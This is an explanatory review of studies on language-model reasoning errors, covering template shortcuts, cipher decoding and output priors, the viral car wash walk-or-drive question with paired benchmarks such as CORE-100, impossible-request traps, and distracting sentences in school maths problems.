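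| Version | Illustration | Home domain's template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Scrambled | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

On the exact wording, the model lost more than half its accuracy when the template changed, even though it had learned the fact. Replacing words with their opposites barely lowered its accuracy. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model had tied each template to a domain, and that this tie can override what a sentence means. The drop on the exact wording was about as large for the largest model (0.54) as for the smallest (0.51).

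The drop is real, but it is less clear that the model was making a mistake. The wording was so vague that the template was the main clue to which fact was wanted. Ontario has a "fundamental association" with Canada, Toronto and many other things. When the researchers used another domain's template for Ontario, the middle-sized model answered "Ottawa River" instead of Toronto, the answer scored as correct. A person who had learned from the same sentences what each template meant might well have done the same.

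Another problem with the antonym result is that the antonyms don't always reverse the meaning. In the antonym version of the country sentence, the place lacks "a superficial detachment" from its country. Lacking a detachment is much the same as having an association, so the original answer is still reasonable. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, including one in which the two names rarely connect. But these prompts have no right answer, and training had taught the model to finish every sentence with a name.

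The scrambled prompts are the best test of whether form alone is enough, because they keep the template but destroy the meaning. The three instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer to only 13 to 24% of them in the home domain. By the team's criteria, a model that relies on the link between template and domain should do well on both antonyms and scrambled prompts. These models did well only on the antonyms, so they evidently needed a sentence that made some sense, or at least contained some familiar kinds of words.

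That makes the study's most striking example rather untypical. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, explains the finding with the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model might answer "France". The model might give that answer because of the grammar, or because "Paris" is the only informative word in the question and is strongly associated with "France". To separate the two explanations, researchers could scramble the word order as well. If the model still answered "France", the template could not be responsible.

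The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence form when the training data tie form to subject. The team built that tie into every sentence, so the results can't show how common the fault is in models trained on ordinary text, where people ask about countries in many different ways.

### The same test on existing datasets

Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in data they had not written. FlanV2 is a widely used collection of training examples that combines existing tasks with a fixed set of instruction templates. Two of its tasks are Sentiment140, which involves classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and e-SNLI, which is based on SNLI.

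With instructions reworded using synonyms, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on Sentiment140 was 0.85 for home templates and 0.48 for the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o mini's from 1.00 to 0.44. On e-SNLI, Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same for both, 0.84 and 0.81. The researchers suggest that it had memorized the examples. It may instead have recognized the task from the two sentences and the list of possible labels, in which case the instruction's wording would matter little.

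The study's definition of a home template makes the large gaps hard to interpret. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they inferred this from the model's correct answers. If a model classified a tweet correctly with three templates and wrongly with two, the three counted as home templates for that tweet and the two as foreign. But a model that fails with one wording will probably also fail with a close synonym of it, whatever the reason. The gaps therefore show that these models were sensitive to an instruction's wording, but they are much weaker evidence that the models had linked a grammatical pattern to a subject.

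Some of the scores also have no simple explanation. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with scrambled instructions but only 0.44 with sensible synonyms. Individual replies are easier to understand. Asked what was *not* the attitude of a cheerful tweet about drawing and playing The Sims, GPT-4o mini replied that the attitude was positive. It answered the usual question and ignored the "not", although it may have treated such an odd request as a mistake.

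Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative" because only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these datasets. They report that the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, which would make reliance on form a safety problem as well as a source of errors. They tested no reasoning models but, according to Zewe, hope to study them next and to try training data with more varied sentence forms.

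### When the right answer is improbable text

The probability of the answer can matter as well as the template of the question, even in tasks where it should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues used tasks with a fixed rule and a single correct answer. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a set number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". To decode "bjy", a reader counts back 13 places from each letter, wrapping from A to Z where necessary, and gets "owl".

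The researchers enciphered a sentence about people "building a bridge of their owl" and gave it to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which decoded "owl" as "own".

Bayes' rule suggests why, with the enciphered letters as the evidence and the probability of the decoded text as the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's reading of the letters favours "owl" by 1,000 to 1, but that "own" is 10,000 times as likely to end the sentence. The odds are then

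10,000/1 × 1/1,000 = 10/1

in favour of "own". For a model that decoded perfectly, the letters would rule out "own" entirely, and no prior could rescue it. The prior matters only because the model's grasp of the cipher is slightly uncertain.

To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make less probable sentences, then shuffled the words of those to make very improbable ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" before shuffling. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the jumbled ones. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% accurate if it was a jumble.

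Those scores are also evidence that GPT-4 was not only guessing likely text. It could not have guessed the jumbled sentences, so it must have applied the cipher to the 13% it got right. The researchers claim only that improbable answers are harder for a model, not impossible. They asked for answers directly, and they note that prompting a model to work in steps can raise its accuracy considerably.

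How often a *task* appears in text made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. A shift of one is the simplest illustration of the cipher, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty does not explain the pattern, since counting back two places is no harder than counting back three.

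OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so C4 is a stand-in. The link between frequency and accuracy is a correlation, since nobody changed the data to see whether accuracy would change too, but a comparison of sorting tasks supports it. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% and 80%. The results for shifts fit less well, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4.

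The mistakes changed as the cipher became less familiar. With a shift of 13, a wrong answer was usually close to the right one. With a shift of ten, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule would predict this, because a model that gets almost no information from the input must rely almost entirely on its prior.

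Other mistakes came from the wording of the request. With a shift of two, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption" and "city council" into "code breaker". The instructions mentioned a cipher, and GPT-4 put words associated with ciphers into its answer. "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the preference for common text that produced "own" can't account for this error.

### Ciphers and reasoning models

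These effects are weaker in OpenAI's o1 but still present. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* tested a preview version from September 2024 on some of the same tasks. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was improbable.

Task frequency had a much weaker influence. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, a rare task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. To check whether the tasks had simply become too easy, the researchers made some of them harder. In a sorting task where every word began with the letter I, o1 again did clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

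They suggest two ways probability could still affect a reasoning model. It might influence each step as the model writes it, or it might make the model more likely to choose a line of reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. They could not check either possibility because OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought hidden.

Two models with visible reasoning provide some support for the second possibility. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) enciphered both English words and made-up ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B often decoded a made-up word, treated the result as doubtful because it was not English, and ran out of space before answering. On the one example tried with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning repeatedly included the same objection but reached the right answer. The objection is reasonable, since most ciphers conceal a meaningful message, but it should not outweigh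 letters the model has already decoded correctly.

Musawi and Lu's main results are for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model but usually wrote out each letter when decoding. It decoded every English text with a shift of three, 80% with a shift of six and 68% with a shift of nine. For made-up words, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%. They conclude that the model probably memorized the enciphered forms of common words. That may explain the perfect score with a shift of three, which Caesar used, but it is less convincing for a shift of nine, which is rare in ordinary text. A prior for English would help with real words at any shift, but not with made-up ones, because a model that misreads one letter of a real word can still arrive at the right word. With only 25 texts of each kind, the differences between shifts are uncertain, but the gap between real and made-up words is large.

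Researchers can also measure a prior directly by removing the evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters, which favour no shift over another, and asked which shift had produced each string. They recorded the probability each model gave to every shift from 0 to 25, converted these probabilities into log-odds, and in effect averaged them over many strings to obtain the model's prior.

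None of the three models treated the shifts as equally likely. The larger of two Gemma 3 models strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's use of a shift of three. A Llama 3.2 model spread its preferences more widely. The experiment shows that the models have a prior over shifts. But the strings contained no evidence about the shift, so the experiment can't show whether the models would give the prior too much weight when they had such evidence.

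The team's second experiment comes closer to showing a fault. It used questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The text never gave enough information to answer them, so the correct option was always "unknown". On questions about age, the larger Gemma model and the Llama model gave "unknown" a low probability, and the Gemma model clearly favoured the answer that matched the stereotype. The smaller Gemma model often divided its probability fairly evenly between the stereotyped answer and its opposite. Such a model looks nearly neutral on the benchmark's usual bias score, although it still draws conclusions about people that the text does not support.

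## The car wash question: a short distance against an unstated requirement

In the cipher tasks, the letters determine the answer, and a model goes wrong by giving them too little weight. Everyday questions often depend on something unstated. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the question states only the distance and not that requirement.

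*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects the failure to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. Any task has countless unstated background facts, and a program has no general method for telling which ones matter. People rarely notice that they are solving this problem, which is partly why so many found the chatbots' answer funny.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

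Four days after the Mastodon post, Wunderlich reported a larger trial in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Over ten tries, only five did so every time: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 gave mixed answers, including GPT-5, which was correct seven times out of ten, and 33 never chose to drive.

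Opper, the company that ran the trial, released the models' answers from the first try along with their reasons. Nearly all the arguments for walking are about the distance. GPT-4o mini wrote that it is "more practical and environmentally friendly to walk rather than to drive". Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned the car, but wrote that "walking will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an automatic wash might need the car inside it, but that "you could walk to the facility first".

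Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on its first run, with an argument about the pollution caused by growing food for people who walk. When Wunderlich ran it ten more times, it gave the same argument each time but answered "walk". Since the same argument came with both answers, it can't be what decided between them. Each answer in the released data also comes before its reasoning, as with the keywords in the news study, so the reasoning may have come too late to influence the answer.

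One explanation is that the models answered without reasoning first. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. One comparison in Wunderlich's data supports this well, since Grok 4.1 got eight out of ten right with reasoning and none without. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, got all ten right, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, got two.

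The polling company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. That figure is rough, because people saw two buttons and, in Wunderlich's words, had "no time to think". Nobody asked for their reasons, so a careless tap counts the same as a misunderstanding. The result would be the same if 43% of people had understood the question perfectly and the rest had tapped at random. Many people get the question wrong in a hurry, but the survey can't show how many would still get it wrong after reading it properly.

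### Moving the car wash further away

A correct answer is also hard to interpret. A model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car must be there, because it has seen the question before, or because it tends to favour driving in general. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which was right every time, explained on its first try that driving was more convenient given "the need to transport cleaning supplies and the car itself". This explanation seems to treat the car as one more thing to transport rather than as the reason walking would fail.

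Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out to separate these possibilities. They began with seven models whose weights are public, so that they could read the probability each one gave to "walk" and to "drive" without having it write anything. Their decision score is the log-odds of walking against driving:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. They wrote the car wash question in six ways, with the distance at 100 metres. Six of the seven models preferred walking in every version. Their average scores ran from +2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) for Qwen3.5-27B to +13.8 (about a million to one) for Qwen3-4B. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six versions.

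The team then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash and also for a trip to buy coffee, where the answer ought to depend on the distance. A model that had grasped the requirement would start to drive to the coffee shop at some point but would drive to the car wash from the first metre. These are the results for five of the seven:

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | First distance at which it drives for coffee | First distance at which it drives to the car wash |
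|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

In every model the two curves had much the same shape, falling as the distance grew, and the car wash curve was lower. The errand therefore always shifted the models towards driving, which was the right direction. But the need for the car only added to the effect of distance, as independent evidence adds to the log-odds, when it should have ruled out walking altogether. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking over driving to a car wash a kilometre away.

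This explains why GPT-OSS-120B was right. The errand shifted its score by 2.5, hardly more than the 2.4 shift for Qwen3.5-27B, which was wrong in all six versions, but the two models had different starting scores. GPT-OSS-120B only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, and at 500 metres it favoured driving, so a small shift was enough to change its answer from walking to driving. Qwen3-4B's score shifted four times as far and still strongly favoured walking, though its scores are more extreme overall. If the researchers had counted only right answers, they would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was the one model that understood the errand.

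The model's success was also fragile. When the errand was fitting a new tyre at a shop 80 metres away, it answered four of six versions correctly, and the errand shifted its score by only 0.5 on average. In Wunderlich's trial, where it had to write out an answer, it chose to drive once in ten tries.

Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between each model's car wash and coffee curves, but these are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate highly. Similar curves also don't by themselves show that a model has failed. In a similar test, the errand was to bring home a large purchase too heavy to carry. The curves again had similar shapes, but the shift, which was too small in the car wash question, was large enough for four of six models to choose correctly at every distance.

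GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away. That score presumably includes some preference for the word "walk" unrelated to distance. The models answered without writing anything first, so the curves describe their immediate answers. A reasoning model that worked through the errand before answering might produce quite different curves.

An earlier version of the paper gave more prominence to a different result, that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The team measured this by changing one phrase at a time and recording how much the score changed. The ratio depends heavily on the replacement phrase. Changing "100m away" to "100km away" makes the distance look enormously important, while a vaguer phrase such as "not far from my home" gives ratios between 0.5 and 19. The latest version uses the ratio only to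 rank the two roughly, with distance usually ahead of the goal.

Even so, the experiments help us assess the reasons that the models gave Opper. "It is only 50 metres, so walk" is a bad argument, but it may be an accurate report of how the models reached their answer, because distance does seem to have been what led them to it.

### Scoring a question together with its opposite

To tell whether a model recommends driving because the errand requires it, researchers need a second question about an errand that can be done on foot. Li and colleagues first tried this on a large scale in the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices. In each prompt, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, competes with an unstated requirement. In one, the user needs to get a car washed before a road trip. In the paired prompt, the user is going to the car wash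 counter to buy a gift card, so walking is fine.

Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 84% on prompts where the requirement applied. It was lowest, at 61.5%, when an object had to be present at the destination, as at the car wash. On 19 scenarios that were each tested with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

But HOB's pairs are not really minimal. The gift card version also leaves out the road trip and adds a friend's birthday. The two halves of a pair differ in length by ten words on average, so a model may have changed its answer for some reason other than the requirement. The team therefore built a second set, CORE-100, of 100 pairs whose halves differ in length by at most two words. For each pair, at least four of five human raters had to prefer one option in the first half and the other in the second. Two other people checked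 that only the intended fact had changed.

The scoring uses two rates. The first, pA, is how often a model picks the option that the requirement calls for (driving, say) when the requirement applies. The second, pR, is how often it picks that same option after the edit has removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always drives has a pA of 1 and a pR of 1, so its selectivity is 0, although it would get full marks on a test made up entirely of car washes. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the required option every time it was needed, for a pA of 1.00. It also picked it 18% of the time when it wasn't, so

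S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

The researchers convert this to a balanced score between 0 and 1:

(1 + S) / 2 = (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91

This is the average of the model's accuracies on the two halves, 1.00 and 0.82. Always answering "drive" would score 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table shows seven of the models, and the S values are calculated from unrounded figures. The last column gives pA for the 16 pairs in which an object must be at the destination.

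| | pA | pR | S | pA when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
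| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

Every model except Llama 4 Scout changed its answer in the right direction in well over half of the pairs. Llama 4 Scout did so in 41 of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters. A model that merely followed the cue would pick the easy option in both halves and have a selectivity near zero. Because only a word or two differs between the halves, these results are fairly good evidence of contextual reasoning, at least in the behavioural sense.

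Models miss the requirement most often when an object has to be present. Averaged over the ten models, pA is 0.73 for those pairs and at least 0.92 for every other type, such as a load too heavy to carry or a shop that is closed. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. The other types may be easier because words in the question point to the requirement. For example, "sofa" suggests a heavy load that needs a van. The tyre question mentions the car only as the thing that needs tyres, so the model has to infer that the car must also make the trip. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not test why these pairs are harder.

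The other failure is applying a requirement that isn't there, which happens at rates from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 39% for Llama 4 Scout. It is about equally common for every type of requirement. A test that used only the first half of each pair would reward this error. It would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first of the ten models and DeepSeek R1 fifth, while selectivity ranks them fourth and second.

The second failure arguably matters less than the first. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to have a car washed can't get it washed. An adviser unsure which errand the user had in mind would therefore be right to lean towards driving. S gives both mistakes equal weight, which is suitable for measuring whether a model can tell the cases apart but not for measuring how good its advice is. The raters also found the second halves less natural to read, so a model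 may sometimes have suspected an unstated complication, although the raters themselves were misled only 10% of the time.

The raters' score is also probably too high, and Li and colleagues call it an optimistic human reference. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of its five raters gave the expected answer to each half, so the raters' S could not have been below 0.60. The same 22 people took part in all three rounds of selection, and some of them rated revised versions of scenarios they had already seen. A new group of people would probably score lower, so the gap between people and the weaker models may be smaller than it appears.

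CORE-100 also shows that the weaker models could reason from the requirement when it was stated but had trouble supplying it themselves. When the team added a clause to each question that stated the requirement without naming the answer, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A clause of the same length and form that did not state the requirement made almost no difference. The study cannot show why the models did not supply the requirement themselves, because it recorded their answers but did not trace the computation.

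Models that grade answers can make the second mistake too. When GPT-5.4 marked a sample of responses using a plain marking guide, its marks matched the answer key exactly. But when the guide also described the requirement from the first half of the pair, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second half as wrong for ignoring that requirement, which no longer applied.

### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

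In the car wash question, one of the two options works. SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), has 1,145 requests in which the user's plan is impossible. A user might plan to carry water with a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model has to identify the plan as impossible and decline to work it out.

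Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5%, and eight of the others passed on less than 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models passed. The team calls this pattern *salience bias*, meaning that conspicuous details lead a model to do a calculation and overlook the conditions that would make it worthwhile.

We can infer little about ordinary use from the low scores, because Wu and colleagues tested their candidate requests on a strong reasoning model, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the ones it passed to make the trap harder to see. They state that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur. The differences between models' scores are more informative than the scores themselves, although the comparison may be unfair to any model that resembles the one used for selection.

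GLM-5.1 pointed out that the task was impossible but did it anyway in 44% of its answers, and passed in 27%. This is the text version of a gap Kawada and Kellis found between a model's stated verdict on an answer and its use of that answer. Some of these replies may have been more sensible than the label suggests. A reply that said the spoon would not hold water and then gave the number of trips for a proper ladle would help the person asking, but a strict marker could fail it for supplying the number.

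The paper also gives a more dramatic figure, that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognizing the trap. This figure excludes every answer in which the model recognized the trap and refused, and it would be much lower if those answers were included.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant common sense but the framing of the task suppresses it. As evidence, they returned to cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again, either revealing the trap or asking about the bare fact with no task attached. Over 90% of the new answers were correct. But the models had already shown that they knew about the problem in these cases, so the result is not evidence about the more common failure in most of the models, where the answer never mentions the problem.

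For the car wash question, there is better evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo replied, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The reply is a heavy hint, as Jo acknowledges, but it does not include the fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

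### Having the model state the task first

If a model has information about the requirement but doesn't use it, a prompt that makes the model spell out the task might help. Jo came across the idea by accident when an interview-coaching program answered the car wash question correctly and other chatbots did not. The program's instructions told the model to use STAR (situation, task, action, result), a format job applicants learn for answering interview questions.

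Jo tested the parts of those instructions separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 tries for each. When told only that it was an expert adviser, the model was still wrong every time. Adding the STAR format to the expert role raised the score to 17 out of 20. Adding facts about the user instead, including what car they had and the driveway it was parked in, raised it to only 6. Adding both raised it to 19.

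Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it had described the task as getting the person there. The model wrote this description before its recommendation, so the description could have influenced the recommendation. But the model may already have been inclined toward one answer, and the description may only have reflected that. Writing the description for the model and checking whether its answer changed to match would have settled the question.

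A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the remedy mostly failed in a real product. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short STAR prompt produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Within the coaching program's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the same format produced 0 correct answers out of 20 with one user's details and 6 out of 20 with another's. Some of the additional lines told the model to begin with specifics. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

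Jo concludes that the longer instructions made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. The example fits this explanation well, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test removing only the answer-first lines. Jo also never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without any prompt, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from STAR and how much from the model being newer.

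A larger problem with both studies is that driving was always the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving every time would have seemed to work. Li and colleagues checked for this by running similar prompts on both halves of the CORE-100 pairs. In one prompt they told the model to think step by step, in another to list the conditions that the goal requires, and in the third to break the goal into steps or resources, which is close to Jo's "task" step. They tried all three on four models, for 12 tests in total, and fixed the analysis in advance.

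Only one of the 12 estimates showed an improvement in selectivity (S) that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which came from breaking down the goal and raised DeepSeek R1's S by 0.04. Half of the estimates were negative. Testing only cases where the requirement applied would have missed the harm to GPT-5.4. When it had to list the conditions first, its accuracy on those cases was unchanged, but it applied absent requirements 5 percentage points more often.

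The team also tried a prompt that almost described the test, telling the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 began to answer as if the requirement always applied. Its S fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on the first halves hardly changed.

These results do not contradict Jo's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the four models, and it scored zero on Jo's question at baseline, while the four already picked the required option 87 to 100% of the time in CORE-100, so most of them had little to gain. But GPT-OSS-120B had the most room to improve, and breaking down the goal made it 5 points less likely to pick the required option. On the present evidence, stating the task first can correct a model that has ignored the purpose of the trip, but it has not helped much with telling when a requirement applies.

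Combining the scores from both halves can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a mixed result look like a modest success. Llama 4 Scout answered 51% of the 500 HOB prompts correctly ten times out of ten normally, and 58% after listing the conditions first. Its score fell from 67% to 57% on prompts with a live requirement, and the overall gain came from prompts where the requirement had been removed. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in HOB, by 11 and 12 points, but not in CORE-100. Li and colleagues say they cannot explain the discrepancy because the two sets differ in too many ways.

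Wu and colleagues report that each of three warnings in the instructions substantially raised the pass rate on SaliTrap. The most effective was an instruction to check first whether the task was feasible. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Until someone tests the same warnings on feasible requests, we won't know whether they help a model recognize impossible requests or just make it object more often.

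### Since the question became famous

The original question is now a poor test. Marina Danilevsky, also interviewed by IBM, said that people who try it at home will no longer get the funny answer, because the question has been all over Reddit and "It's been learned." In a later run on Opper's site, one of the reasons an answer gave for taking the car was that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test". This is true of the published results, but it isn't a reason to drive.

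In May 2026, chorrocks informally reran a version of the test on a dozen systems in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, and most still failed. Pairing the questions offers some protection against memorized answers, because a model that had learned "drive to the car wash" as a slogan would also recommend driving there for the gift card. Li and colleagues accept that the question's fame may have raised scores on the first question in each CORE-100 pair.

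Neither CORE-100 nor SaliTrap covers models released since July 2026, and the older results may not hold for them. On prompts where an object had to be present, DeepSeek's V4 Pro picked the required option in 96% of its answers, up from 85% for the earlier R1. OpenAI's models did not improve on the corresponding HOB prompts, where GPT-5.2 scored 63% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%.

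## Mathematics: from distracting sentences to computer-checked proofs

The car wash question leaves out a fact that decides the answer. School arithmetic problems usually give exactly the facts the solver needs, so researchers can run the opposite test by adding a fact that should change nothing. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models this way and concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training text. The paper is one of the best-known arguments for that claim. The strongest argument against it also comes from mathematics. Two years after the paper, a mathematician working with a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

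### School problems with an irrelevant sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues started with GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote harder versions, with one or two extra conditions that affect the answer, and a version called GSM-NoOp, with an extra statement that doesn't affect it. They gave every model eight solved examples and had it write out its steps.

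In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The stronger o1-preview made a similar mistake on a shopping problem that asked what the shopper should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

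The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

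The scores with new names and numbers are evidence against simple recall. A model that had only memorized the answers to the public problems would get almost nothing right once the numbers changed, but GPT-4o scored the same as before. Changing only the names also made less difference than changing only the numbers, although names are more clearly a surface feature.

The irrelevant statements lowered scores far more, and did so for every model, even though contextual reasoning would have left the answers unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems in the training text contained only necessary information, so models learned to turn every statement into an operation. For example, they often multiplied when a problem included the word "discount", whatever the context. This resembles the riddles, which models treated as having a trick because riddles nearly always have one.

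Another result fits that explanation less well. In one condition, all eight solved examples were versions of the problem the model had to solve, with the irrelevant statement left out. A model that copied the nearest pattern would have copied the solution and got the problem right. Some weaker models improved a good deal, but others hardly improved. A strong tendency to follow the examples in front of them therefore doesn't explain why those other models subtracted the small kiwis.

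### How the drops have held up

The evidence for the smaller drops, from new names and numbers, is weak. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) reanalysed them and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. Harder arithmetic may also explain part of any real decline. In the paper's example template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500.

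Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the study on 20 of the original open models and found a significant drop in eight. They confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers, and once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed no drop when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, so arithmetic was probably its main difficulty. They found no explanation except patterns learned in training for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, which is far too few to support a conclusion about language models in general.

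In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point. They accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

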